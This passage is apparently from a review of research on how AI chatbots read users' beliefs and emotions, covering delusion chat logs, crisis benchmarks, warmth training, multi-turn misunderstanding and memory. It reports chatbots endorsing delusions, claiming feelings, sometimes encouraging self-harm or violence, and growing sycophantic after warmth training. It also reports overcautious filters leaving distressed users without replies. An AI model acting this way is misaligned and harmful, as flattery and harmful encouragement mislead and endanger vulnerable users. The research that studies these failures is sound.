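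The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences could come from endorsement making people more stubborn, disapproval making them more apologetic, or both. The researchers measured what people said they would do after a single interaction, and didn't check whether they made amends. Still, the effect appeared when people discussed their own quarrels. It was smaller than in imagined quarrels, as might be expected when people already knew their own side of the story.

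### Chat logs from users with delusions

Most of those participants had ordinary disagreements. A few users develop delusions, which are beliefs that don't change despite contrary evidence, and some have done so during long conversations with chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such users. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. Some users believed they had discovered new physics, and others believed the chatbot was conscious.

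All the logs in the study came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or from their families. Many belonged to a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study therefore can't show how common such cases are, or whether chatbots caused them.

The paper describes how the chatbots replied, using a model to label every message. On a sample, the model's labels matched the researchers' majority judgment about 78% of the time. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as conscious or as having feelings in 21.2%. The paper gives the overall share of sycophantic messages as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures are hard to interpret because the category includes summarising what the user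 has just said, which a careful listener would also do.

After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations tended to continue for more than twice as many messages as they did after other messages. The researchers can't say whether the romance kept people talking or whether people who were already deeply involved became romantic.

The team manually checked the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots discouraged violence in only about 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33% and 17%.

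Newer models aren't reliably better. For *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team replayed excerpts from 18 of these users' chats and had older and newer models write the next reply. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of its replies. GPT-4o did so in 50.3%, more than the older GPT-4-turbo's 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1%. The original chatbots' rate was 86.2%, but that is a poor baseline because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbots behaved badly.

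The excerpts contained at most 20 messages, while many of the real conversations were far longer. When the researchers included 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of the increase could come from copying the original chatbots' many bad replies in those earlier messages. But in a separate analysis that accounted for this, longer histories were still associated with more delusional content and less discouragement of harm.

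## Recognising emotions and responding to them

Some of the users in those chat logs wrote about suicide, and correcting their delusions would not have been enough to keep them safe. To respond well to an emotion, an assistant has to notice it, identify its cause, judge what the person needs and write a reply that provides it. The shop owner made the first two steps easy by saying what she was terrified of. An assistant that also knew what she needed could still have failed at the fourth step by putting "make a copy of the file" at the bottom of a long list.

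### Tests of emotional intelligence

Models do well at the early steps on written tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five multiple-choice tests that psychologists designed for people. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker picks what Alfonso most likely feels from a list that includes joy, regret and the correct answer, relief. In another, a colleague in tears says he is losing his job, and the test-taker, who has a meeting in ten minutes, chooses among five ways to respond.

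The models dated from around the end of 2024 and included ChatGPT-4, o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table gives their average scores and those of the people in the tests' original validation studies.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | What someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
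| GECo Regulation | Helpful thoughts about one's own setback | 86% | 56% |
| STEM | The best action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Management | How to respond to another person's emotion | 75% | 45% |

Many of the human participants were students. Some of the test items are public, so the models may have seen them in training, but memorised answers probably don't explain all of their results. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as hard overall as the originals. Newer models are also good at naming states of mind, as GPT-5 was on DialToM.

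Three of the five tests involve choosing what would help, not just naming an emotion, and the models beat people on those as well. But each item makes it obvious that emotions are the subject, sums up the situation in a few sentences and lists the possible responses, and the person in the story never replies. An assistant has to notice, without being told, that a feeling matters to a request about something else, think of a response and fit it around the task. High scores on these tests are therefore evidence of explicit theory of mind, which SimpleToM showed does not guarantee that a model will use what it infers.

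### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take the later steps when a user is in crisis. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and nearly always three in the other 419, where the user's messages stay the same whatever the model replies.

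Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do, such as giving the number of a crisis line. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many more. They also gave every item a weight from 1 to 20. Three other models judge the final reply by majority vote, and

score = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

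If a checklist had three items weighted 18, 12 and 10, a reply that met the first two would score 30/40, or 75%.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the 25 models tested, at 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. The clinicians' replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist. Scores varied far more by type of item.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
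| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row is the least informative about care, because the instructions for drafting the checklists called for a disclaimer every time. The row above it is more worrying, because several models showed compassion in over 85% of cases but offered calming steps in fewer than half. Models also did not do noticeably better when the danger was more immediate.

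In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item about recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest. Even so, in a random sample of 200 of these conversations, the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. It typically missed an item by giving general advice to seek support where the clinician had wanted a specific service or safety step.

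Models averaged 74.2% on single-turn conversations and 68.5% on longer ones. The longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding checklists, so this gap doesn't show that models get worse as a conversation goes on. The scoring rule may also contribute, because it counts only the final reply. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in that sample of 200, the model had suggested a source of help earlier and didn't repeat it at the end. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to rate each turn separately, but dropped the ratings because the clinicians hardly agreed.

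### Disagreeing about what the user needs

These models seem to fail somewhere between recognising a crisis and acting on it. A second experiment suggests that they often fail at the third step, judging what the person needs. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models pairs of replies to the same conversation, one written by the model itself, which had missed an item, and one by a clinician, which met it. They asked the model which reply was better. Separately, they showed it the missed item and asked which reply met it.

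For items carrying 85% of the missed weight, the model could tell that the clinician's reply met the item but didn't choose that reply as the better one. Models failed to tell the replies apart for only 4.1% of the weight. When the missing item concerned crisis resources, 39% of the models' explanations argued that leaving it out was right.

Some of this was due to style. The models chose the reply that met the item 34% of the time when another model had written it, and 10% of the time when a clinician had. The experiment can't show why a model left something out when it first wrote its answer, or whether the clinicians' judgment was better. The clinicians barely agreed on which replies they would send, and the paper presents its scores as a count of criteria met, which may not reflect the quality of care.

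Other tests have found similar trouble with the third step. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude gave crisis resources when users signalled self-harm, but couldn't reliably choose between informing, listening and referring. It recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support. (Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be adults.) Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that all the models they tested relied on formulaic replies and often misjudged the user's circumstances. A formulaic reply can be kind and contain the right phone number without addressing what the person has just said.

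### Distress that the user doesn't mention

Suppose a man writes that he lost his job this morning, then asks for help with letters for his children to open when they grow up. Either half would be unremarkable alone, but together they might mean that he is thinking of suicide, or that he finally has time for something he has wanted to do for years. The assistant has to connect the bad news to a request that isn't about feelings. It could offer to help with the letters, and ask how he is coping and what made him want to write them.

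Models often fail to connect a user's distress with what the user is asking for. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most still helped too readily with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent.

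The suicide test in a benchmark from the company Mpathic used 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. They did less well on eating disorders than on suicide risk. Users with eating disorders may describe their behaviour as dieting, discipline or fitness. A model that accepts this description has misread the user, and its advice about calories might do harm even if it is accurate. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. also found that models handled indirect signs of risk poorly.

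### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that an assistant that pays more attention to users' feelings can handle their beliefs worse.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained GPT-4o, Qwen-32B, Mistral-Small and two sizes of Llama on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The researchers compared each model with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

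The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the average in its main analysis. The researchers also added to some questions a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's attitude to the model or what was at stake, and sometimes a wrong answer that the user believed.

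| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration for, or deference to, the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These figures come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. But sadness had a large effect, while anger and happiness had no clear effect of their own. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

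Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on new replies doesn't by itself make a model less accurate.

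### Why sympathy turns into agreement

A user who is sad and thinks the Earth is flat needs sympathy for the sadness and a correction about the Earth. People often find it hard to give both at once, and soften the truth for a struggling friend, so comfort and agreement tend to occur together in the writing that models learn from. Training a model to be more comforting may therefore also make it more likely to agree with users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that human raters may reward warmth over correctness.

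The method may have strengthened the link. It made replies warmer through features such as empathy, informal wording and "validating language". Telling someone that their feelings make sense is close to telling them that they are right. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to keep the facts unchanged and checked 50 of its rewritten replies, but a model trained on thousands of validating replies could still learn to validate whatever the user says.

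This leaves open whether the trade-off is necessary. A single reply can be both warm and accurate. In an example OpenAI published, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT thanks them for saying how they feel, tells them plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues also showed that tone and agreement can affect readers separately.

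Getting a model to do this consistently is harder. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in the system prompt without changing the model itself, the loss of accuracy was usually smaller and varied more between models, but it could still reach 14 points when users stated a wrong belief. They suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but didn't test this. A fair trial would train one copy of a model on warm replies that correct the user and another on ordinary warm replies, then give both the same questions with and without the user expressing sadness. If the first copy sounded as warm as the second and stayed as accurate as the original model, the trade-off between warmth and accuracy would come from the training data.

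Anthropic saw something similar when it had newer models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. According to its December 2025 post about users' wellbeing, Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic hadn't selected ones that had gone wrong. It attributes the differences between models to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, since it had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users. In simulated conversations that the same models handled from the start, all three scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions, so reducing the tendency to push back evidently didn't stop Opus 4.5 from improving on Opus 4.1.

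### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI updated GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that replies in real use fell short of the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often after the update. The table gives results on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult. An automated grader produced the first two columns of figures. The last column shows how clinicians rated the updated model compared with the older GPT-4o.

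| Topic | Met the guidelines, earlier GPT-5 | Met the guidelines, updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their verdicts. A score near 100% on the automated test therefore means the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, which some clinicians might dispute in a given case.

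In May 2026 OpenAI turned to risks that only become clear over time, such as a harmless-looking request that follows signs of distress in an earlier chat. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries", which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations if there is a serious concern. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. The company gives no starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

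Anthropic trains Claude to respond with compassion and point people towards human support. It also runs a classifier, a small model that scans chats on Claude.ai for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with local helplines. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages showing clear risk, and the older Opus 4.1 to 97.2%. The gap was much wider in longer conversations, where Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Opus 4.1 56%. When the models had to continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, the figures were 91% for Opus 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1.

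Progress hasn't been steady since. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on Claude.ai had largely fixed the problem. People who use the same models through another company's app may not get that prompt.

### The costs of caution

An assistant can also respond to distress that isn't there. Because crises are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as with the premise checkers. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others (both figures are invented). In a million messages, it would catch 450 of the 500 and wrongly flag 9,995 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

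OpenAI accepts some false alarms in measuring these conversations, since a system that required stronger evidence would miss more people at risk. How many false alarms an assistant should tolerate depends on what they trigger. A banner with a helpline number briefly irritates most people. Changing the assistant's answer is worse, because a novelist may lose help with a chapter, and someone who mentioned a bad day may feel managed and say less next time.

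Even a correct guess about someone's feelings can lead to the wrong reply. A widower who asks how to close his wife's bank account is probably grieving, but he may only want to know which documents to bring. Three paragraphs of condolence would make that information harder to find.

The published tests provide little evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic reports that its 4.5 models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests on these topics, but that figure doesn't count answers that include an unnecessary helpline number. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries, but an average over ordinary chats could easily hide the few people whose summaries were wrong. DistressBench can't detect needless referrals either, because all its users are in distress, and it wouldn't penalise a model that recommended a crisis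 line to everyone.

DistressBench exposed one safeguard that reacted to the wrong signal. Up to 7.5% of conversations with Claude Fable 5 ended in an empty reply, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a filter on the service they used. The model returned an empty reply in 34.2% of attempts at conversations in which the user grew increasingly agitated and 13.0% of those involving psychosis, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The filter apparently responded to hostility, so it left angry and frightened people without an answer. Fable 5.1, a later version, returned an empty reply in 1.7% of attempts.

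## Misreading requests as a conversation goes on

Misunderstandings are harder for a user to spot than an empty reply, because the conversation continues and each side may take the other's next message as a sign of agreement. People catch many of them by building common ground as they talk. They ask what the other person meant, repeat a detail to confirm it, and correct a wrong reading once they see it ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"). Linguists call such a correction a repair. The shop owner's assistant could have asked why she suspected the configuration file before telling her to reset it.

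### How often assistants ask

Early chatbots rarely checked that they had understood the user. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had language models write replies within existing human dialogues. The models asked for clarification and acknowledged what was said less often than people did, and their replies seemed to assume a shared understanding.

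Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, two services that used OpenAI's models. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of typed conversations in which a person plays a booking assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and on a sample its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three researchers.

The AI assistants clarified something in 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 6%. The people playing booking assistants also clarified in only 2% of turns, so a low rate isn't a fault in itself. But corrections made up only 3% of their users' turns, compared with 18% for users of the AI assistants. Some of that difference must come from the tasks, since booking a hotel leaves less room for misunderstanding than most of what people ask a chatbot. The AI assistants also gave more than the user had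 reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. An assistant can avoid asking a question by covering several readings of a request in a long reply, but the user then has to find the part that applies.

Signs of failure early in a conversation predicted more later. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening messages showed that an earlier attempt had failed, for instance by rewording a request. After one such message, the next message was another 30% of the time. In Bing Chat, the figure rose from 8% to 32%. A difficult request could cause both failures, so these figures don't prove that the first led to the second. In about one in ten WildChat sessions, the user started over on a request they had made in the previous half hour.

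The researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages. For each message, the correct choice is to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or simply answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly 23% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. They were right for 96% of messages that needed no question and about 2% of those that did. The correct choices depend on another model's forecast of how the user would continue. That model's forecasts were only a little better than chance overall, but Shaikh and colleagues kept only messages for which the forecast had been right.

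### How a guess becomes an assumption

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, use a school mathematics problem that shows what can happen when an assistant doesn't wait or ask. Jay wants to make 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The user might instead give these facts one message at a time, starting with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The replies here are invented. After learning that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, the assistant answers three hours, assuming that none will melt. The user's next message mentions the melting, and the assistant adjusts its answer when it should start again. It reasons that 24 snowballs will melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, so Jay needs 4.2 hours.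 This ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra time.

Laban and colleagues tested how often models make this mistake. They took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces that together contained the same information. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one piece per message. As a control, they gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The scores below, out of 100, are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study.

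| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one message | Pieces spread over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, spreading out the instruction lowered scores by 39% on average. Scores with the list format were about 95% of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

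To separate lost ability from unreliability, the researchers compared each model's good and bad runs on the same instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell from 83 to 71 on good runs and from 70 to 20 on bad ones. The models could often still do the task, but users could no longer rely on them to do it.

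These measures may understate the loss of ability. Four of the six tasks are scored either 0 or 100. A model that solves such a task in six runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score, 100, as one that solves it every time, and the whole difference between them counts as unreliability.

The models tended to answer too early, rely on their own earlier answers and neglect information from the middle of the conversation. They also wrote long replies, which contained more assumptions. Repeating all the user's information at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 93.0 when it had the original instructions. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report that warning the models to expect incomplete requests added only about one point. They advise users to ask the assistant to gather everything they have told it, then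 paste the result into a new conversation.

Unlike real users, the simulated users never changed their minds and always supplied every necessary fact. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation. But the simulated users didn't object to wrong assumptions as real users often do, which could have made the models look worse.

### Newer models

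Laban's team later repeated the test on newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six tasks and found that scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger fall for GPT-5.2, from about 91 to 48.5, but it left out captions and summaries, where scores have less room to fall. The newer models still have the problem, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

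Models also score lower on real follow-up questions. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' conversations, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Since the follow-ups are different questions, they may be harder.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause some of its failures. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, this turned 51% of the failures into successes but 15% of the successes into failures. The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points. Scores for commands to other software rose by 22 points, while scores for code fell by 13, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

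In another experiment they replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the score. Some would have improved if rerun without changes, but in a smaller test on Qwen3-14B the edits helped more than rerunning did. A model's early guess can cause a later failure, though deleting everything the model has said is a poor way to fix it.

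### Why assistants answer too soon

One proposed cause is that post-training rewards the next reply and takes no account of where the conversation goes. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. With invented numbers, a rater gives 0.9 to an answer that fits the user's meaning, 0.2 to one that doesn't, and 0.4 to a clarifying question. If a question leads to the right answer one turn later, the user's delay costs 0.1:

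answer at once: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55
question, judged alone: 0.40
question, judged by the answer it leads to: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80

The model learns to guess when trained on the first two values, and to ask when trained on the first and third. If it were 90% sure of the meaning, answering at once would be worth 0.83 and asking would waste the user's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) therefore penalizes models for their questions as well as scoring whether they find the right meaning. Llama 4 Scout did much worse on the combined score than its success rate would suggest.

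The most direct evidence for this cause is the 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that training on people's preferences between replies reduced clarification and similar acts. Liu and colleagues argue that guessing is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. Researchers have begun to reward models for asking questions, based on the answers those questions lead to, as in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) and *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026). But while rewarding the next reply helps explain why a model guesses, it is a weaker explanation of why the model keeps its guess after learning more.

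Liu and colleagues suggest that when a user adds a detail, models mistake it for approval of their previous reply. People often signal acceptance by moving on, so the inference is reasonable if the user has read the reply and agrees with it, but it is wrong if the user has skimmed a long answer and is only adding a fact.

They also claim that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because the information needed to interpret the user is missing from the conversation. That may be true of many real requests, but missing information can't explain the losses in Laban's test, where the user has supplied everything by the end and the same pieces in a single message are enough for the models to do the task. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so training can remove most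 of this loss.

### When the user's state of mind changes

So far the user's goal has stayed the same while the assistant learned more about it. A user's beliefs, feelings and intentions can also change during a conversation, as they did when the shop owner found the library update and stopped panicking.

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, a benchmark built on 1,100 social contexts, each with two characters who meet in five successive scenes. In one context, Angela worries about Kevin's unhappiness at work, and by their next meeting he has started to dread going in. The 78,100 multiple-choice questions cover what a character believes, feels, intends or does in one scene, and how these change and affect one another between scenes. Ten graduate students answered a sample of the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for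 them and for GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested.

| State | People, one scene | People, changes | GPT-4o, one scene | GPT-4o, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 44.5 |
| Emotion | 89.5 | 78.7 | 91.7 | 45.8 |
| Intention | 79.0 | 73.8 | 87.5 | 51.9 |
| Action | 76.7 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 55.6 |

GPT-4o outscored the students on three of the four states within a scene, but fell far behind them on questions about how those states changed. It scored 64.0% over all questions, compared with 77.7% for the students. The ten models scored an average of 44.7 percentage points below the students.

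That average exaggerates the gap in understanding. DeepSeek-V2 scored 7.2%, probably less than guessing would, which suggests it often failed to answer in the required format. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the characters' states and the dialogue, and some of the answer options differ very little. For example, the options for how Angela's emotion changed include from "concern" to "sad" and from "concern" to "growing concern and worried". GPT-4o's drop is harder to explain this way, since it handled the format and similar wording well within a single scene. However, all ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

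*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) argues that models have particular trouble retrieving a belief after a newer one has replaced it. In one example, Alex assumes a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager explains that it needs 24 hours' notice. Models reliably identified a character's current belief but were much worse at recalling the earlier one. Across all questions, the six models scored between 35.7% and 63.3%, while guessing would score about 25%.

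Psychologists have found similar effects in people, whose recent memories can interfere with older ones, but the mechanism in language models may be different. The models did best on questions about when a belief had changed, so the problem isn't a general inability to notice change. However, the dialogues often marked that moment with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized", which may have made it easy to find.

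An assistant often needs to track what a user used to believe as well as what they believe now. If the shop owner asks why her first repair failed, a good explanation has to start from what she thought was wrong when she tried it. An assistant that tracks only her current view might explain the library update without mentioning that the reset was unnecessary and wiped her payment settings.

### Hearing how sure someone is

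Users also hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. A user who writes "maybe it's the configuration file?" is probably more willing to consider other causes than one who writes "It must be the configuration file."

Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, tested whether eight language models could estimate such differences from negotiations over camping supplies, video chats between strangers and typed bookings. The models' estimates explained at most 7% of the variance in people's certainty. Giving the average for everyone would explain 0%, and perfect estimates would explain 100%. In one video chat, a listener responded to a stranger's stories with "mm", "yes" and "wow". Llama 3.1 70B estimated the listener's certainty of liking the speaker at 90%, but the figure derived from the listener's own rating was 27%.

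People found the task hard too, and polite words are poor evidence of liking. The measure also differs from doubt about a fact. The researchers converted ratings of satisfaction or liking into probabilities, so someone who liked a stranger only moderately would count as uncertain, even if they were sure how they felt. The result is better evidence that models misjudge how strongly people feel than that they would miss the "maybe" in a message about a broken shop.

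### Remembering users between conversations

Memory could spare users from repeating themselves. If an assistant had stored a note that the shop owner wasn't a programmer, it could have explained how to save a copy of the file without her having to ask. But it would also have needed to recognize that the note was relevant to her request. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system called Mem0, which stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, the model's average score on requests spread over several messages rose only from 53.6 to 56.5.

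They got a much larger gain, to 73.9, by having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request. This model followed rules drawn from earlier failures, such as collecting every number the user had given and ignoring the assistant's guesses. The rules let it apply lessons from earlier conversations to new ones, but they described how the simulated users revealed information, and those users all did so in much the same way. Neither result shows how well an assistant would understand a particular person after months of use.

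Even when the relevant history is available, a model may stop using it. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal agents, which can draw on a user's past records, keep basing their answers on those records as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5 did so in all three states tested in 76 of 100 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more clearly, and the smaller open models generally declined more.

More history can also make an assistant more agreeable. In DelusionEval, described earlier, longer histories were associated with more delusional content and less discouragement of self-harm. Those histories came from the same conversation, so the result suggests that stored memory may carry a similar risk but does not test it. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic also included new uses of memory, but how much they contributed is unknown.

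A stored note can also become outdated. Suppose an assistant noted last year that the shop owner was a beginner, and treats this as 95% certain. She has since learned to program, and now writes a message that an experienced user would be four times as likely as a beginner to write. By the updating rule given earlier, the probability that she is a beginner falls only to 83%. Without the note, it would fall from 50% to 20%. With the note, three such messages would lower it to 23%, if each counts as separate evidence, but by then she would have received several replies written for a beginner. Storing the date with each note would let the assistant trust old notes less, and asking whether she still wants the basic steps could correct the mistake in one turn.

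## What misread users cost in joint work

When an assistant relies on an outdated note that a user is a beginner, the now-experienced user gets a few unneeded explanations. The harm was greater for the shop owner, who lost her payment settings. To measure such harm directly, researchers would give similar people the same task with two versions of an assistant that differ only in how accurately they infer what users believe and feel. The studies of joint work only come close to this. Some measure how much real people gain or lose by working with an assistant, but don't vary what it infers about them. Others vary what the assistant knows about the user, but use simulated users.

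### The medical-advice trial

The largest measured loss comes from a randomised trial of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

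Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each source named at least one relevant condition.

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
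| The model, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, during a chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, after the chat | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The groups didn't differ significantly on the level of care, where only about 43% of all answers were right.

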